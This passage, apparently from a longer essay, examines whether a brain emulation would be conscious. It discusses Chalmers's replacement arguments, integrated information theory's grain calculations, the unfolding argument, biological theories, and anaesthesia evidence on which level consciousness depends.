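4. If it vanishes at a single step, swapping one neuron for its chip and back would switch a whole field of experience off and on. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law with such a jump.
5. If it fades, there is someone in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe experiences pale pink where he would once have seen bright red, and his throbbing headache is the faintest twinge. But he says, and judges, that the red is vivid and the headache is bad.
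6. Joe is rational and attentive, and none of his mental processes has broken down, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that experience never faded, in which case the robot is conscious too.

John Searle imagined a version in which the patient realises that he is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the brain's organisation is exactly what it would have been without the surgery, so nothing in it could constitute the patient's new belief, his horror or his wish to scream. Some real patients do deny that they are blind, but Chalmers points out that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't.

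This argument shows at most that the robot experiences something. The robot might still see blue where the person sees red. The dancing-qualia argument is meant to rule this out too.

1. Suppose the robot does see blue, and replace the person's brain in ten steps of one-tenth each. Red and blue are so different that at least one of the steps must change the experience noticeably.
2. Before that step, install the next set of chips beside the neurons they would replace, as a backup circuit with a switch.
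3. Flip the switch. The colour of an apple on the desk changes from red towards blue, and flipping the switch back restores it.
4. The brain's organisation is the same in both positions, so the person notices nothing, even while staring at the apple.

Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than the case of Joe. He adds that if the material mattered in this way, our own experiences might be dancing all the time, because the molecules in our neurons constantly change while the neurons keep functioning in the same way.

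Chalmers concedes that his argument has some loopholes. A series of unnoticeable changes could add up to a slight shift in experience, say from dark red to a slightly darker red. Another loophole, speed, is more relevant to emulation. Nobody can switch between circuits that run at different speeds, so the argument doesn't rule out that running a brain at 1/120 of its natural speed, as the Fudan team did with their model, would change its experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to matter when nothing else does.

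Both arguments concern what the laws of nature allow, not what is logically possible, and Chalmers presents their conclusion as plausible, not proven. Their weak point is what they assume about introspection. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that it isn't absurd for introspection to miss a real change in experience if the signals passing from the back to the front of the brain stay exactly the same.

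This objection has force. The chips are designed to send the rest of the brain the same signals the neurons did, so the person wouldn't notice a change even if there was one. And anyone who distrusts the robot's claim to be conscious has little reason to trust Joe's, since chips increasingly produce his claims too. The arguments then depend on the general principle that a rational, attentive person can't be so wrong about their own experience, but all the evidence for that principle comes from people whose brains are made of neurons. The arguments make it harder to believe that the critical level is finer than the cut-off, but they don't rule it out.

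### How large a part can the surgeon replace?

Chalmers applies his principle only to organisation "fine enough to determine the behavioral capacities and dispositions" of the system. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough and a coarser level might be. The argument therefore can't help anyone find which level is fine enough. A builder first has to show that a level reproduces behaviour, including what the person would do after a coffee, a fever or a year of learning. The argument then gives a reason to think that the level preserves experience too.

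What the argument would prove also depends on the size of the replaced part, because the argument does not depend on what happens inside that part.

Suppose surgeons replace each cortical column with a box that gives the right output for every sequence of inputs. If the signals between columns determine everything the person does and judges, there is again an intermediate case like Joe, and the conclusion is that experience doesn't depend on individual neurons. But the surgeons could go on to replace a whole visual area, then a hemisphere, and finally the entire brain with a single box, and the same reasoning would seem to prove behaviourism.

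The argument must fail at some point as the boxes get larger. Joe is puzzling only because he still makes judgements that could be wrong. Once a box is large enough to contain the processes that make up a judgement, correct outputs no longer guarantee that anyone is judging anything. A single column is probably small enough for the argument to hold, but a visual area is a harder case. If judgements about colour happen elsewhere in the brain, the argument would imply that the feedback loops inside the area could be removed without changing experience, and a supporter of recurrent processing theory would reject that.

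If a chip replaces a single neuron, it has to match everything the neuron does to its surroundings, including its spikes, the chemicals it releases, its response to neuromodulators and the way its synapses change. Chalmers allows for replacing glia too, if they contribute. If the chips do all this, the argument implies that dendrites and ion channels matter to experience only through these effects. The artificial network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained could be a starting point for the chip's program, but it would first need a way to learn. None of this supports level 4 in particular. If leaving out the dendrites' computation changes what the person does, a point neuron isn't a functional copy and the argument doesn't apply to it.

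Suppose the surgeons replace each ion channel with an artificial pore that opens under the same conditions and lets the same ions through. Most people would probably accept that experience survives this. But the neuron keeps its currents, electric field and dendrites, so it follows only that experience doesn't need those particular proteins, not that an emulation must include ion channels.

In all three cases, the result is still a physical network whose parts act on one another at the same time. A program on an ordinary processor is not such a network, so getting from the chips to an emulation takes another step. Chalmers provides one by imagining tiny people in place of the chips. They gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of every part's state, until one person does all the work. He thinks the same reasoning applies as long as the pattern of cause and effect survives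 among the marks on paper. Someone who thinks that hardware matters could accept every chip replacement and still reject this last step, and an ordinary emulation is more like the one person working from records than the network of chips.

### Nations and storms

Ned Block's objection is that the population of China could, in principle, reproduce the organisation of a brain, with people exchanging messages as neurons exchange signals. He finds it bizarre to suppose that the nation would then have a mind of its own. (With 1.4 billion people and 86 billion neurons, each person would have to stand in for about 60.)

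Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to see how 100 billion neurons could give rise to experience, and yet they do. The gradual argument also applies, because surgeons could in theory replace neurons one at a time with people connected by radio. This answers Block's intuition fairly well, since nobody has experience of nations organised like brains. But it doesn't show that the nation would be conscious, and the loophole about speed is large here. People take seconds to do what neurons do in milliseconds, so the surgeons would first have to slow the brain down enormously for the replacement to work.

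Searle argues that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of a brain to produce a mind. Chandaria and colleagues respond that a simulated calculator really does add. A simulation keeps whatever depends on the algorithm and loses whatever depends on the material, and adding doesn't require a particular material the way a storm requires water. Searle is therefore assuming that consciousness depends on the material, while a functionalist who compares it to the calculator is assuming that it depends on the algorithm.

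The storm example is also a slightly unfair comparison. A storm wets its surroundings, but a computer connected to fans and sprinklers could do that too, and an emulation with a robot body would also act on the world. Consciousness, the property in dispute, is internal, and we can learn little about it from storms or calculators.

### Do full functions leave room for other materials?

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, accepts for the sake of argument that the same organisation always brings the same experience, but doubts that anything very different from a brain could have that organisation. A neuron does much more than send all-or-nothing signals, and evolution has entangled its signalling with its metabolism. ATP, for example, is both the cell's fuel and a signal, as in the zebrafish that gave up swimming. Neurons also respond to gases that diffuse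 through tissue, and they continually alter themselves. Cao counts these internal changes as part of a neuron's output because they affect how it will respond later. She adds that the relevant unit may sometimes be a single dendrite.

The more jobs a part has, the fewer materials can do them all. Cao illustrates this with colour. Nobody thinks being greyish pink is one of the brain's functions, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, so the laws of nature may not permit a green copy.

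Chalmers anticipated part of this, writing that if silicon can't do a neuron's job, no silicon copy exists and the principle of invariance isn't affected. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle could hold even if no conscious system without neurons, glia and the like is physically possible. The principle would then be true but wouldn't help anyone who wanted to build an emulation.

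Cao's point counts more against replacement chips than against software. A chip has to absorb real gases, fit into the space a neuron leaves and keep up with its neighbours, whereas a program can represent a gas as a number. She anticipates this reply, noting that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, so a simulation that is possible in theory may need more time and space than are available. Her argument applies only if the model has to include individual proteins, and in many cases a few slow variables may be enough.

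The lobster circuits that Prinz and colleagues modelled fit both sides of the dispute. Many different circuits can produce the same rhythm, which looks like multiple realizability on a small scale. But such circuits respond differently to heat and stress, so the more conditions a description of a circuit's function includes, the fewer ways there are to build it. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about copying narrow abilities under restricted conditions, and confines her doubts to an organism's brain function as a whole.

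### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Mandelbaum argues against the idea that uploading a connectome would be enough to copy a mind. A wiring diagram leaves out hormones and neuromodulators, yet in *C. elegans* neuromodulation affects every neuron and synapse. Drugs can also make people sleepy, excited or tranquil, probably without changing any connections. He concludes that functionalists must adopt "subneural functionalism", on which the parts that matter are smaller than neurons, perhaps much smaller. The alternative is a biological theory, on which consciousness requires our specific hardware. He doesn't endorse the biological theory but considers it a serious possibility.

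Either theory, if true, is a problem for emulation. Under the biological theory, an emulation on a computer has no experience. Under subneural functionalism, builders need far more data and understanding than the connectome provides, and if they had to copy every molecule, the project would be hopeless for a long time.

This is a good argument against using the connectome alone, but the roadmap never proposed that. It predicted that emulation would need levels 4 to 6 and probably every neuromodulator, which is far more detail than a wiring diagram but far less than a copy of every molecule. Mandelbaum's evidence also concerns the cut-off as much as the critical level, because testosterone and sedatives change what people do as well as how they feel. A model that omitted them would fail to emulate behaviour, regardless of what it experienced.

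He also argues that consciousness matters to people who want only intelligent uploads. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no motivation, and without desires it might not even have beliefs. It would be a giant calculator that nobody knew how to direct. But an upload that sat idle for lack of motivation would fail criterion 4, and its builders would know they had left something out. If it worked, argued and pursued its plans as the original person did, it would be equally useful whether or not its motives were real. Whether they were real would still matter a great deal to anyone who hoped to survive as that upload.

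## Which theories say that a faithful emulation could still lack consciousness?

According to integrated information theory and several biological theories, an upload could behave as the original person did but feel nothing. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a certain pattern of physical cause and effect. In the biological theories, it depends on what living tissue is made of, or on what the tissue has to do to stay alive. Adding detail by moving from level 4 to level 10 would satisfy few supporters of these theories, because they object to running the emulation on a computer rather than to missing detail in the model.

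A model's level of detail is easy to confuse with the physical organization of the hardware that runs it. A level 6 model records how much ATP, the cell's fuel, each part of a neuron contains. The program can silence the simulated neuron when that number reaches zero, but the number doesn't power anything, and the computer runs on mains electricity. A chip with a physical circuit for every neuron could run a fairly coarse model, yet its parts would act on one another much as neurons do.

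*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which has the same relevant measurable properties and works through the same relevant causal processes. By this definition, even a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer is only a simulation. The theories disagree about which properties are relevant.

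### How integrated information theory chooses a grain

Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. It starts from experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start from the brain. Its supporters hold that every experience exists for its own subject, is specific, forms one whole, has definite borders and has a structure. They then look for physical systems with the same five properties, defined in terms of cause-effect power. This is the ability of parts to change one another's states and to be changed in turn.

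Definite borders require a definite grain. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) lists brain regions, groups of neurons, single neurons, molecules and atoms among the possible units, with time steps from microseconds to minutes. Only one combination can be the right one for a given experience, and in principle a calculation picks it out:

1. Set the smallest parts to each possible state and record the chance of every next state.
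2. Take a candidate set of parts. Calculate how strongly its present state determines its own next state and narrows down its own previous state.
3. Cut the set into pieces in every possible way, replacing the influence between pieces with noise. The cut that does the least damage gives the set's integrated information, written φ (phi).
4. Repeat this with small parts merged into larger units, and with several time steps merged into one.
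5. Keep the version with the highest φ. Overlapping sets, including finer and coarser descriptions of the same parts, then have no experience of their own.

A merged unit may have only two states, and its parts together must have a higher φ than any smaller set of them. Without the second rule, merging parts that hardly interact could produce a conscious system.

*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two parts, A and B. Each part switches on or off with a probability that depends on its own state and its neighbour's.

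| Own state now | Neighbour now | Chance of being on next |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.05 |
| Off | On | 0.06 |
| On | Off | 0.05 |
| On | On | 0.95 |

Suppose both parts are off. If a coin toss replaces B's influence on A, the chance that A stays off falls from 0.95 to 0.945, the average of 0.95 and 0.94. The connection has little effect in this state, so φ for the pair is only 0.005.

The pair has four joint states, and there are 14 ways to sort them into "on" and "off" without putting them all in one group. The best way is to call the pair on only when both parts are on. If it is on, it stays on with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If it is off, the chance that it turns on is 0.0025 when both parts are off and 0.003 when one is on, or about 0.0028 on average. The merged unit nearly always keeps its state, and its φ is

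0.9109 × log₂(0.9972 / 0.5473) = 0.788

The chance that the unit was off one step ago, given that it is off now, is 0.9109. The fraction compares the unit's chance of being off after an "off" state (0.9972) with its chance of being off when a coin toss sets the previous state (0.5473). The same calculation for the next step gives 0.863, and the theory uses the smaller number. Merging has raised φ about 150-fold, so on this theory the system exists for itself as one unit rather than two.

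Merging also raises φ in the other examples. In a system of four parts, the highest φ without merging is 0.044, and merging the parts into two pairs raises it to 1.004. In a system of eight parts, merging each half into one unit and two time steps into one raises φ from 0.135 to at least 1.118.

The grain with the highest φ is not necessarily a cut-off. In the two-part example, the merged description isn't quite closed, because the merged state doesn't show whether 0.0025 or 0.003 applies. The choice of grain also depends on the version of the theory. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) returns to a two-part example with a revised φ, and whether merging gives a higher φ now depends on how random the parts are. This dependence on the version is awkward because the theory treats the grain as a fact about the system.

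### The grain of a human experience

Nobody has done this calculation for a brain. Even with 40 two-state parts, the first step would involve about 1.1 trillion starting states. The theory's supporters therefore use minicolumns as an illustration. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) explains that if these groups of neurons had the highest φ, single neurons, proteins and whole regions could not also be units of the same experience. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the time step might then be about 30 milliseconds, close to the interval below which people perceive two events as simultaneous.

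On this view, a change in when or how often a neuron fires could clearly affect the rest of the brain, but it would change the experience only if a minicolumn switched between its two states. An emulation might therefore need to reproduce individual spikes to get behaviour right, even though the experience depended on the coarser states of minicolumns.

The same rule is meant to explain why people are conscious and nations aren't. If each citizen's brain has a higher φ than the nation, the nation is excluded. IIT can therefore answer Block's example of the population of China without relying on intuition.

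### A computer that imitates four parts

Even a coarse grain doesn't help builders who use an ordinary computer. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compared a small system with a computer that simulates it perfectly. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result.

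The original has four units, P, Q, R and S, which act directly on one another. The computer has 117 units, including registers for the four simulated states, a program that contains the original's rules, a clock, and a multiplexer that looks up the next state. It takes eight updates to compute each step of the original, and it reproduces the original's sequence of states exactly.

The four original units form a single system with a high φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero and splits into 24 small systems. Each has a Φ (capital phi, the theory's measure of the amount of consciousness) of at most 6. So IIT implies that the computer contains 24 tiny experiences unrelated to the system it is simulating, rather than none at all.

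The team then simulated a different set of four units. The new units' pattern of causes differed greatly from the first set's, but the computer's stayed simple and much the same, because only the contents of its memory had changed. Merging the computer's units into larger ones didn't reproduce the pattern of the units it simulated either. The computer sends everything through a few bottlenecks, so the number that stands for P can affect the number that stands for Q only through shared machinery. φ is also very sensitive to one-way connections. If a clock drives the other units and none of them affects the clock, φ for the whole is zero, because a cut that blocks only their influence on the clock changes nothing.

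Tononi and Christof Koch argued in *Consciousness* (2014) that even a program that simulated the biophysics of every synapse, axon and neuron would not be conscious, just as a simulated star doesn't bend the space around the computer. They suspected that the computer would break up into many tiny systems, each existing on the very fast timescale of the machine's clock.

For a real computer, the conclusion is only suspected. The four-unit calculation is exact, but nobody has done one for a cluster of graphics processors that exchange spikes. Marshall and colleagues argue that one could extend their design to simulate anything without making its pattern of causes any richer. Their argument is persuasive for that design, but a large parallel machine has a different layout, even though it also has clocks, shared memory and bottlenecks.

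### Why brain-like hardware might be different

IIT doesn't require neurons for consciousness. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Neuromorphic chips are the obvious candidates for such a brain because their units influence one another directly, without a central processor. They are also much harder to analyse because they lack the bottlenecks that keep φ low in an ordinary computer and simplify its calculation.

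Marshall and colleagues propose to program a model of such a chip to imitate a small system and compare the two systems' patterns of cause and effect. They expect one of three results. The chip might have hardly any integrated structure, a rich structure that matches the original's, or a rich structure unrelated to the function the chip performs. If the third result held for an emulated person, she would complain of a headache, as her original would have, while having a quite different experience that she could never mention.

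IIT also gives a reason to reject Chalmers's replacement argument, though an uncomfortable one. If surgeons replace neurons with separate chips connected in the same way, φ might persist throughout. If they instead connect the remaining neurons by radio to one conventional computer, φ must fall at some point while the patient's behaviour stays the same. The fall could be sudden, because under IIT only the set of elements with the highest φ is conscious, and a small change can alter which set that is. IIT would then be a fundamental law with a sudden jump, and Chalmers said he knew of no such law.

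Murray Shanahan uses variations on the replacement argument against IIT in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He stresses that, if the theory is right, no program would be conscious, not even a flawless simulation of a human brain.

### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues made a different objection, directed at both IIT and recurrent processing theory, in *The unfolding argument* (2019). They questioned whether a theory that identifies consciousness with causal structure can be tested.

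The argument depends on replacing a system that has feedback with one that has none but gives the same output. Suppose a unit flips its state whenever it receives a 1. After three inputs, its state shows whether the number of 1s was odd. The unit has feedback because its next state depends on its present one. A chain of three separate units can give the same answer. The first handles the first input and passes its result to the second, which handles the second input, and so on. No unit in the chain influences itself or any earlier unit, so the chain's φ is zero.

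One can "unfold" any network with feedback like this for a limited time, at a price. A brain that updated every millisecond would need 3.6 million copies of each neuron to cover one hour, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ neurons. Nobody will build that, but the argument needs only the possibility:

1. Researchers learn what people experience from what they say and do.
2. For any network with feedback there is an unfolded one with the same outputs.
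3. Both networks would therefore give the same reports in every experiment.
4. If researchers believe the unfolded network's reports, IIT is false, because that network has a φ of zero. If they don't, no experiment of this kind can show that IIT is right about it.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or unscientific. They argue that measuring φ directly wouldn't help, because the experiment was supposed to test whether φ accompanies experience.

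IIT's supporters can reply that the argument gives too much weight to reports, because their theory starts from experience. Marshall and colleagues treat the existence of one's own experience as beyond doubt before any measurement. People can know that they are conscious without reporting it. Their research programme first tests the theory in healthy adults, the only case where they consider consciousness certain, and then extends it to animals, brain-injured patients and machines.

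This is a reasonable answer to the charge of being unscientific, since scientists routinely extend theories to places they can't visit, such as the centre of the sun. But the answer doesn't settle the case of an emulation. In healthy adults, the brain's causal structure and the functions it performs are always found together, and Marshall and colleagues themselves mention evolutionary reasons for this. A theory based on causal structure and one based on function could therefore both pass every test on humans and still disagree about a computer. IIT's conclusion about emulation then depends on whether its five properties are essential to experience and, even if they are, on whether φ is the right way to translate them into physics.

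### Does a program have causes of its own?

The unfolding argument also causes trouble for functionalists. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) call their earlier definition of functional states incomplete. It counted two states as the same if no sequence of inputs would ever make the system's outputs differ, so a network with feedback, its unfolded version and a gigantic table of answers all have the same functional states. Kanai and Ma want to compare what happens when someone intervenes on a system's internal parts, for example by disturbing a feedback loop and seeing how later perception changes.

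Kanai and Ma also distinguish two relations between a machine and a computation. A machine *implements* a computation if its physical states can be matched to the computation's states in a way that holds for all inputs, not just for one recorded run. It *intrinsically realizes* the computation if those states are also real distinctions in the machine, rather than groupings chosen by an observer, and disturbing them makes a difference. They conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of intrinsic organisation, any system that realizes the same organisation has the same consciousness, even if people call it a simulation. They don't claim that present computers qualify.

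An emulation could pass at least one version of their test. If an engineer changes the number that represents one neuron's voltage, the numbers for its neighbours change as the neighbours' voltages would in the brain. An unfolded network or a table of answers would fail, because it has no single part that represents that neuron over time. Supporters of IIT would reply that the engineer has changed a memory cell, which affects its "neighbours" only through a processor that does the same for every other number. Both sides agree about what the machine does, but not about whether influence that passes through shared machinery counts as influence between the parts.

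I don't think anything discovered so far settles whether a faithful emulation would be conscious. But Kanai and Ma are right that calling something a simulation isn't an argument that it lacks consciousness, and that anyone who says it does should identify the missing structure. Integrated information theory (IIT) does this better than most theories, because it specifies the structure and gives a formula for it.

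### Biological computationalism

Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, accept that brains compute but argue that they do it in a way digital computers don't. According to their "biological computationalism", brain computation is hybrid, since spikes are separate events that occur within continuously changing voltages and chemicals. It also can't be separated into independent scales, from ion channels to the activity of the whole brain, and it is shaped by metabolism because the brain has to save energy.

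The hybrid part seems the easiest for a builder to handle. A computer has to round continuous quantities, but noise in the brain limits how much precision can matter. If noise blurs a voltage by 0.1 millivolts over a range of 100 millivolts, only about 1,000 values are distinguishable, and ten bits can store them. Computers normally use 32 or 64. If continuity matters to experience for some reason other than its effects, more bits won't help, but then the claim is no longer about what the brain computes.

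Inseparability sounds more threatening, since it appears to contradict the whole idea of a cut-off. It doesn't follow, however, that a system with influence in both directions between scales has no closed coarse description. Imagine many neurons, where xᵢ is the activity of neuron i and m is the average over all of them:

dxᵢ/dt = a m − xᵢ

The average acts on every neuron, and every neuron contributes to the average. Yet averaging the equation over all neurons gives

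dm/dt = (a − 1) m

so the present average is all one needs to predict the future average. The description is exactly closed, even though influence runs both ways.

A small change to the equation breaks this:

dxᵢ/dt = m − xᵢ²

Now the average, m, changes at a rate equal to m minus the average of the squares. If every neuron is at 0.5, the rate is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If half are at 0 and half at 1, m is still 0.5, but the rate is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The average alone is no longer enough to predict how it will change, so a builder would have to keep the individual neurons, or perhaps add a variable for how widely their activity is spread. Either model can include influence in both directions. A level 5 model with electric fields already does, because its ion channels produce the field and the field acts back on the channels.

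The inseparability claim could be an empirical claim that no coarse description of the brain comes close enough to closure. The remedy would then be a finer model, and the evidence so far is mixed. One slow variable may stand in for much of an astrocyte's chemistry, but lobster circuits with the same rhythm can have hidden differences that appear when the water warms up. The claim could also be about physical realization, meaning that the hardware itself must have processes coupled across scales. In that case, no model on an ordinary computer would be enough, however fine.

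Milinkovic and Aru make the second claim and use the first to support it. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* says that the physical and energetic properties of living material are "constitutive of", or part of, the computations that can support consciousness. Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation* adds that the material doesn't have to be biological if it carries out the right kind of hybrid, inseparable and energetically grounded computation. Research in Estonia (2026) describes the aim as finding a physical system whose algorithm is inseparable from its own dynamics. A digital emulation wouldn't be such a system, even if it predicted every spike.

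The step from the first claim to the second is weak. Techno-Science's *A New Theory to Explain Consciousness* gives as the reason that changing the brain's physical implementation changes the computation itself. This is true of many changes to ion channels, but it may only show that ion channels belong in the description of the computation, and a builder could agree and include them. A partly sympathetic blog post by The NESS (2025) treats "scale-inseparable" as meaning that hardware and software can't be separated. But the inseparability of scales and the inseparability of hardware and software are different claims, and the second needs its own argument. Milinkovic and Aru might still be right about consciousness, but coupling between scales isn't enough to show it.

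### Life and metabolism

Anil Seth defends a broader view called biological naturalism. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) defines it as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Seth doesn't claim that consciousness requires carbon, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

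Part of Seth's case concerns the limits of computation, which he defines as what a Turing machine does when it follows rules to change symbols one step at a time. Only the order of the steps matters, so an emulation could pause for a year between two steps without changing the computation. In a brain, however, timing is part of the physical process. Seth lists fine timing, continuous electromagnetic fields and freely diffusing neurotransmitters as things that might contribute to the mind without being computations in this sense. He accepts that computers can approximate many such processes, but says the approximations will generally not be exact.

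A close approximation is enough to reproduce behaviour. The argument is stronger if what matters is the process itself. Seth's examples of metabolism, digestion and blood circulation illustrate this better, because they involve particular materials, and a simulation of digestion does not become digestion however accurate it is.

He still has to explain why consciousness should be more like digestion than like adding. He argues that brains evolved to keep bodies alive. On his account, a brain constantly predicts and regulates the body's condition, and emotions and the sense of self grow out of that regulation. The regulation extends down to the metabolism of single cells, so there is no obvious point where the "software" stops and the living material begins. Because this account ties consciousness to what physically realizes it, simulating the metabolism would not be enough.

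A connection between consciousness and life is plausible, especially for feelings such as hunger, fear or pain, but it is much less clear that metabolism itself is necessary. Some patients are awake while a machine oxygenates and pumps their blood, so a person can be conscious when equipment has taken over much of the body's self-maintenance. Seth could correctly reply that the patient's cells are still alive, but he would then need to explain what their metabolism contributes besides keeping the neurons working.

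*A theory of neural emulators* (2024) takes the opposite view, arguing that once a model recreates both the neural states and the way they change, nothing is left to explain. This doesn't answer Seth, because it assumes that a mind, unlike digestion, can be reproduced by simulating it, which he disputes.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a more radical argument. It starts from the premise that computation is only an observer's description of a physical process and has no causal power of its own. It concludes that if human consciousness does have causal power, no purely computational system can reproduce everything a conscious person does. On this view, a faithful emulation would be impossible rather than unconscious, and the behaviour of even the finest model would eventually differ from a person's. An emulation that met criterion 4 would be evidence against this argument but not against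 Seth's view. The premise is also doubtful as applied to computers, because a computer's voltages have causal effects however people interpret them.

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith connected the origins of subjective experience with the way living cells maintain themselves. In *Metazoa* (2020) he added that, besides sending signals to particular targets, neurons together produce rhythms and waves of electrical activity that spread over large parts of the brain. He thinks these patterns may be part of what experience is. A computer can calculate such a wave from point to point, but no corresponding wave passes through its processors. This too is a claim about physical realization. It would rule out consciousness in an emulation on today's computers but leave it possible on other hardware that had the right patterns.

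According to *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024), he also argues that two systems can be functionally similar to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how finely one describes them. An emulation might then share the brain's coarse organisation but differ in the fine details. If consciousness depended on functional similarity, there might be no sharp critical level, and it could be partly indeterminate whether an emulation had experiences like ours.

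### Dendrites, fields and microtubules

Other theories tie consciousness to a particular mechanism. If consciousness depends on how pyramidal neurons combine the signals that reach different parts of their dendrites, a conscious emulation needs at least level 5, with active dendrites.

If the brain's electromagnetic field is what is conscious, an emulation would need level 5 detail with ephaptic effects just to calculate the field. To be conscious, it would also need hardware that produces a real field of the right shape.

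If consciousness arises from quantum states in microtubules, the emulation must model the brain at level 11, and the machine running it would probably need to contain such quantum states itself.

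## What evidence could show which level consciousness depends on?

To find the critical level, the one consciousness depends on, researchers would hold a brain's coarse state fixed, vary the finer detail and find out whether experience changes. The coarse state might be which neurons fire and when, and the finer detail might be the states of proteins. If experience changed, the coarse level would leave out something that consciousness depends on. If experience never changed, however much the detail varied, the critical level would be no finer than the coarse one. The roadmap's test for behaviour has the same form, but researchers can observe behaviour, whereas they have to infer experience.

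### Screening off

Let C mean that a person is having an experience, M the coarse state of the brain, and m the finer detail. The coarse state "screens off" the detail if

P(C | M and m) = P(C | M)

The left-hand side is the probability of experience given both the coarse state M and the detail m, and the right-hand side is the probability given M alone. If the two are equal for every m, anyone who knows M learns nothing more about experience from m.

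In an invented example, researchers sedate volunteers 200 times, half the time with drug A and half with drug B. Each time, they note whether brain activity consists of slow waves or a more complex pattern, then wake the volunteer and ask about any experience just before waking. The table gives two possible sets of results.

| Pattern and drug | Sessions | Experience reported, first set | Experience reported, second set |
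|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves, drug A | 80 | 8 (10 per cent) | 8 (10 per cent) |
| Slow waves, drug B | 40 | 4 (10 per cent) | 20 (50 per cent) |
| Complex, drug A | 20 | 18 (90 per cent) | 18 (90 per cent) |
| Complex, drug B | 60 | 54 (90 per cent) | 54 (90 per cent) |

In the first set, the activity pattern screens off the drug. Volunteers report experience in 10 per cent of sessions with slow waves and 90 per cent with complex activity, whichever drug they receive. The overall figure is higher for B (58 per cent, against 26 per cent for A) only because B produces slow waves less often. In the second set, the pattern doesn't screen off the drug, because volunteers report experience during slow waves five times as often under B as under A.

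The second set doesn't establish that experience depends on molecules, because a better coarse description might screen off the drug. For example, drug B might produce slow waves in only half of the cortex, and a description based on recordings from both halves would include that difference. The first set isn't conclusive either, since a third drug might not fit the pattern.

### What anaesthetics have in common

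General anaesthetics come close to this experiment, because they act on different molecules but all make people unresponsive. Propofol strengthens inhibition at GABA receptors, ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, and dexmedetomidine reduces the release of noradrenaline. Since 2024, several teams have asked whether such drugs all cause the same large-scale change in the brain.

Eisen, Kozachkov and colleagues, in *Propofol anesthesia destabilizes neural dynamics across cortex*, began with propofol. They recorded from about 250 electrodes in four cortical areas of two macaques and estimated how quickly the activity settled after a disturbance. The simplest version of the idea is

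dx/dt = −λx + u(t)

where x is the deviation from normal activity, u is the disturbance and λ is the speed of recovery. If λ is 10 per second, 63 per cent of a deviation disappears in 0.1 seconds. If λ is 5, the same recovery takes 0.2 seconds. Under propofol the team's measure of instability nearly doubled, and it fell again after the animals opened their eyes. ("Unstable" here means slow to settle, and doesn't mean that the activity explodes.)

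The same laboratories then compared all three drugs. Trafton reports in *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain* that each drug destabilised the cortex in the same way, and that Earl Miller, one of the senior researchers, said you can't tell from the measure which drug an animal received. *Similar destabilization of neural dynamics under different general anesthetics* adds that the destabilisation closely followed moment-to-moment changes in consciousness.

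Miller's group found a second candidate in the timing of brain waves. In *Convergent effects of different anesthetics on changes in phase alignment*, Bardon, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025) gave two animals ketamine and dexmedetomidine. Both drugs pushed the waves in the upper and lower prefrontal cortex of each hemisphere out of step with each other, by roughly half a cycle over 20 millimetres, and brought the two hemispheres more into step (Orenstein, *Different anesthetics, same result*).

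The widest comparison covers six species: humans, macaques, marmosets, mice, zebrafish and roundworms. Cockerill (2026), in *Your Brain Under Anesthesia Behaves Surprisingly Like a Worm's, Scientists Discover*, reports that under anaesthesia, activity in all six became less coordinated between regions and harder to predict from past activity. In an earlier version of the study, *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny*, Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues computed more than 6,000 statistical features for each recording.

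If these findings hold, they count against the idea that losing consciousness requires one particular receptor. But researchers don't yet agree on what the common change is. In *Dynamical criticality during induction of anesthesia in human ECoG recordings*, Alonso, Proekt and colleagues (2014) concluded that propofol makes neural dynamics more stable, and *Single-trial classification of awareness state during anesthesia by measuring critical dynamics* reports the same for monkeys under several drugs. Eisen's team suspects that the earlier work had too few electrodes and too simple a model. When they tried that kind of model on half-second stretches of their own data, it predicted the next moment worse than assuming that nothing would change. In *Propofol anesthesia induces a brain state of intermediate consciousness*, Dissouky and colleagues still describe propofol's effect on the stability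 of human networks as unclear. Luppi's team also found that activity becomes unrelated to its past sooner under anaesthesia, whereas Eisen's found that it recovers more slowly from a disturbance. The two results may be compatible, since most of Luppi's data track blood flow over seconds and Eisen's electrodes sampled a thousand times a second, but nobody could yet specify a single M that both teams would accept.

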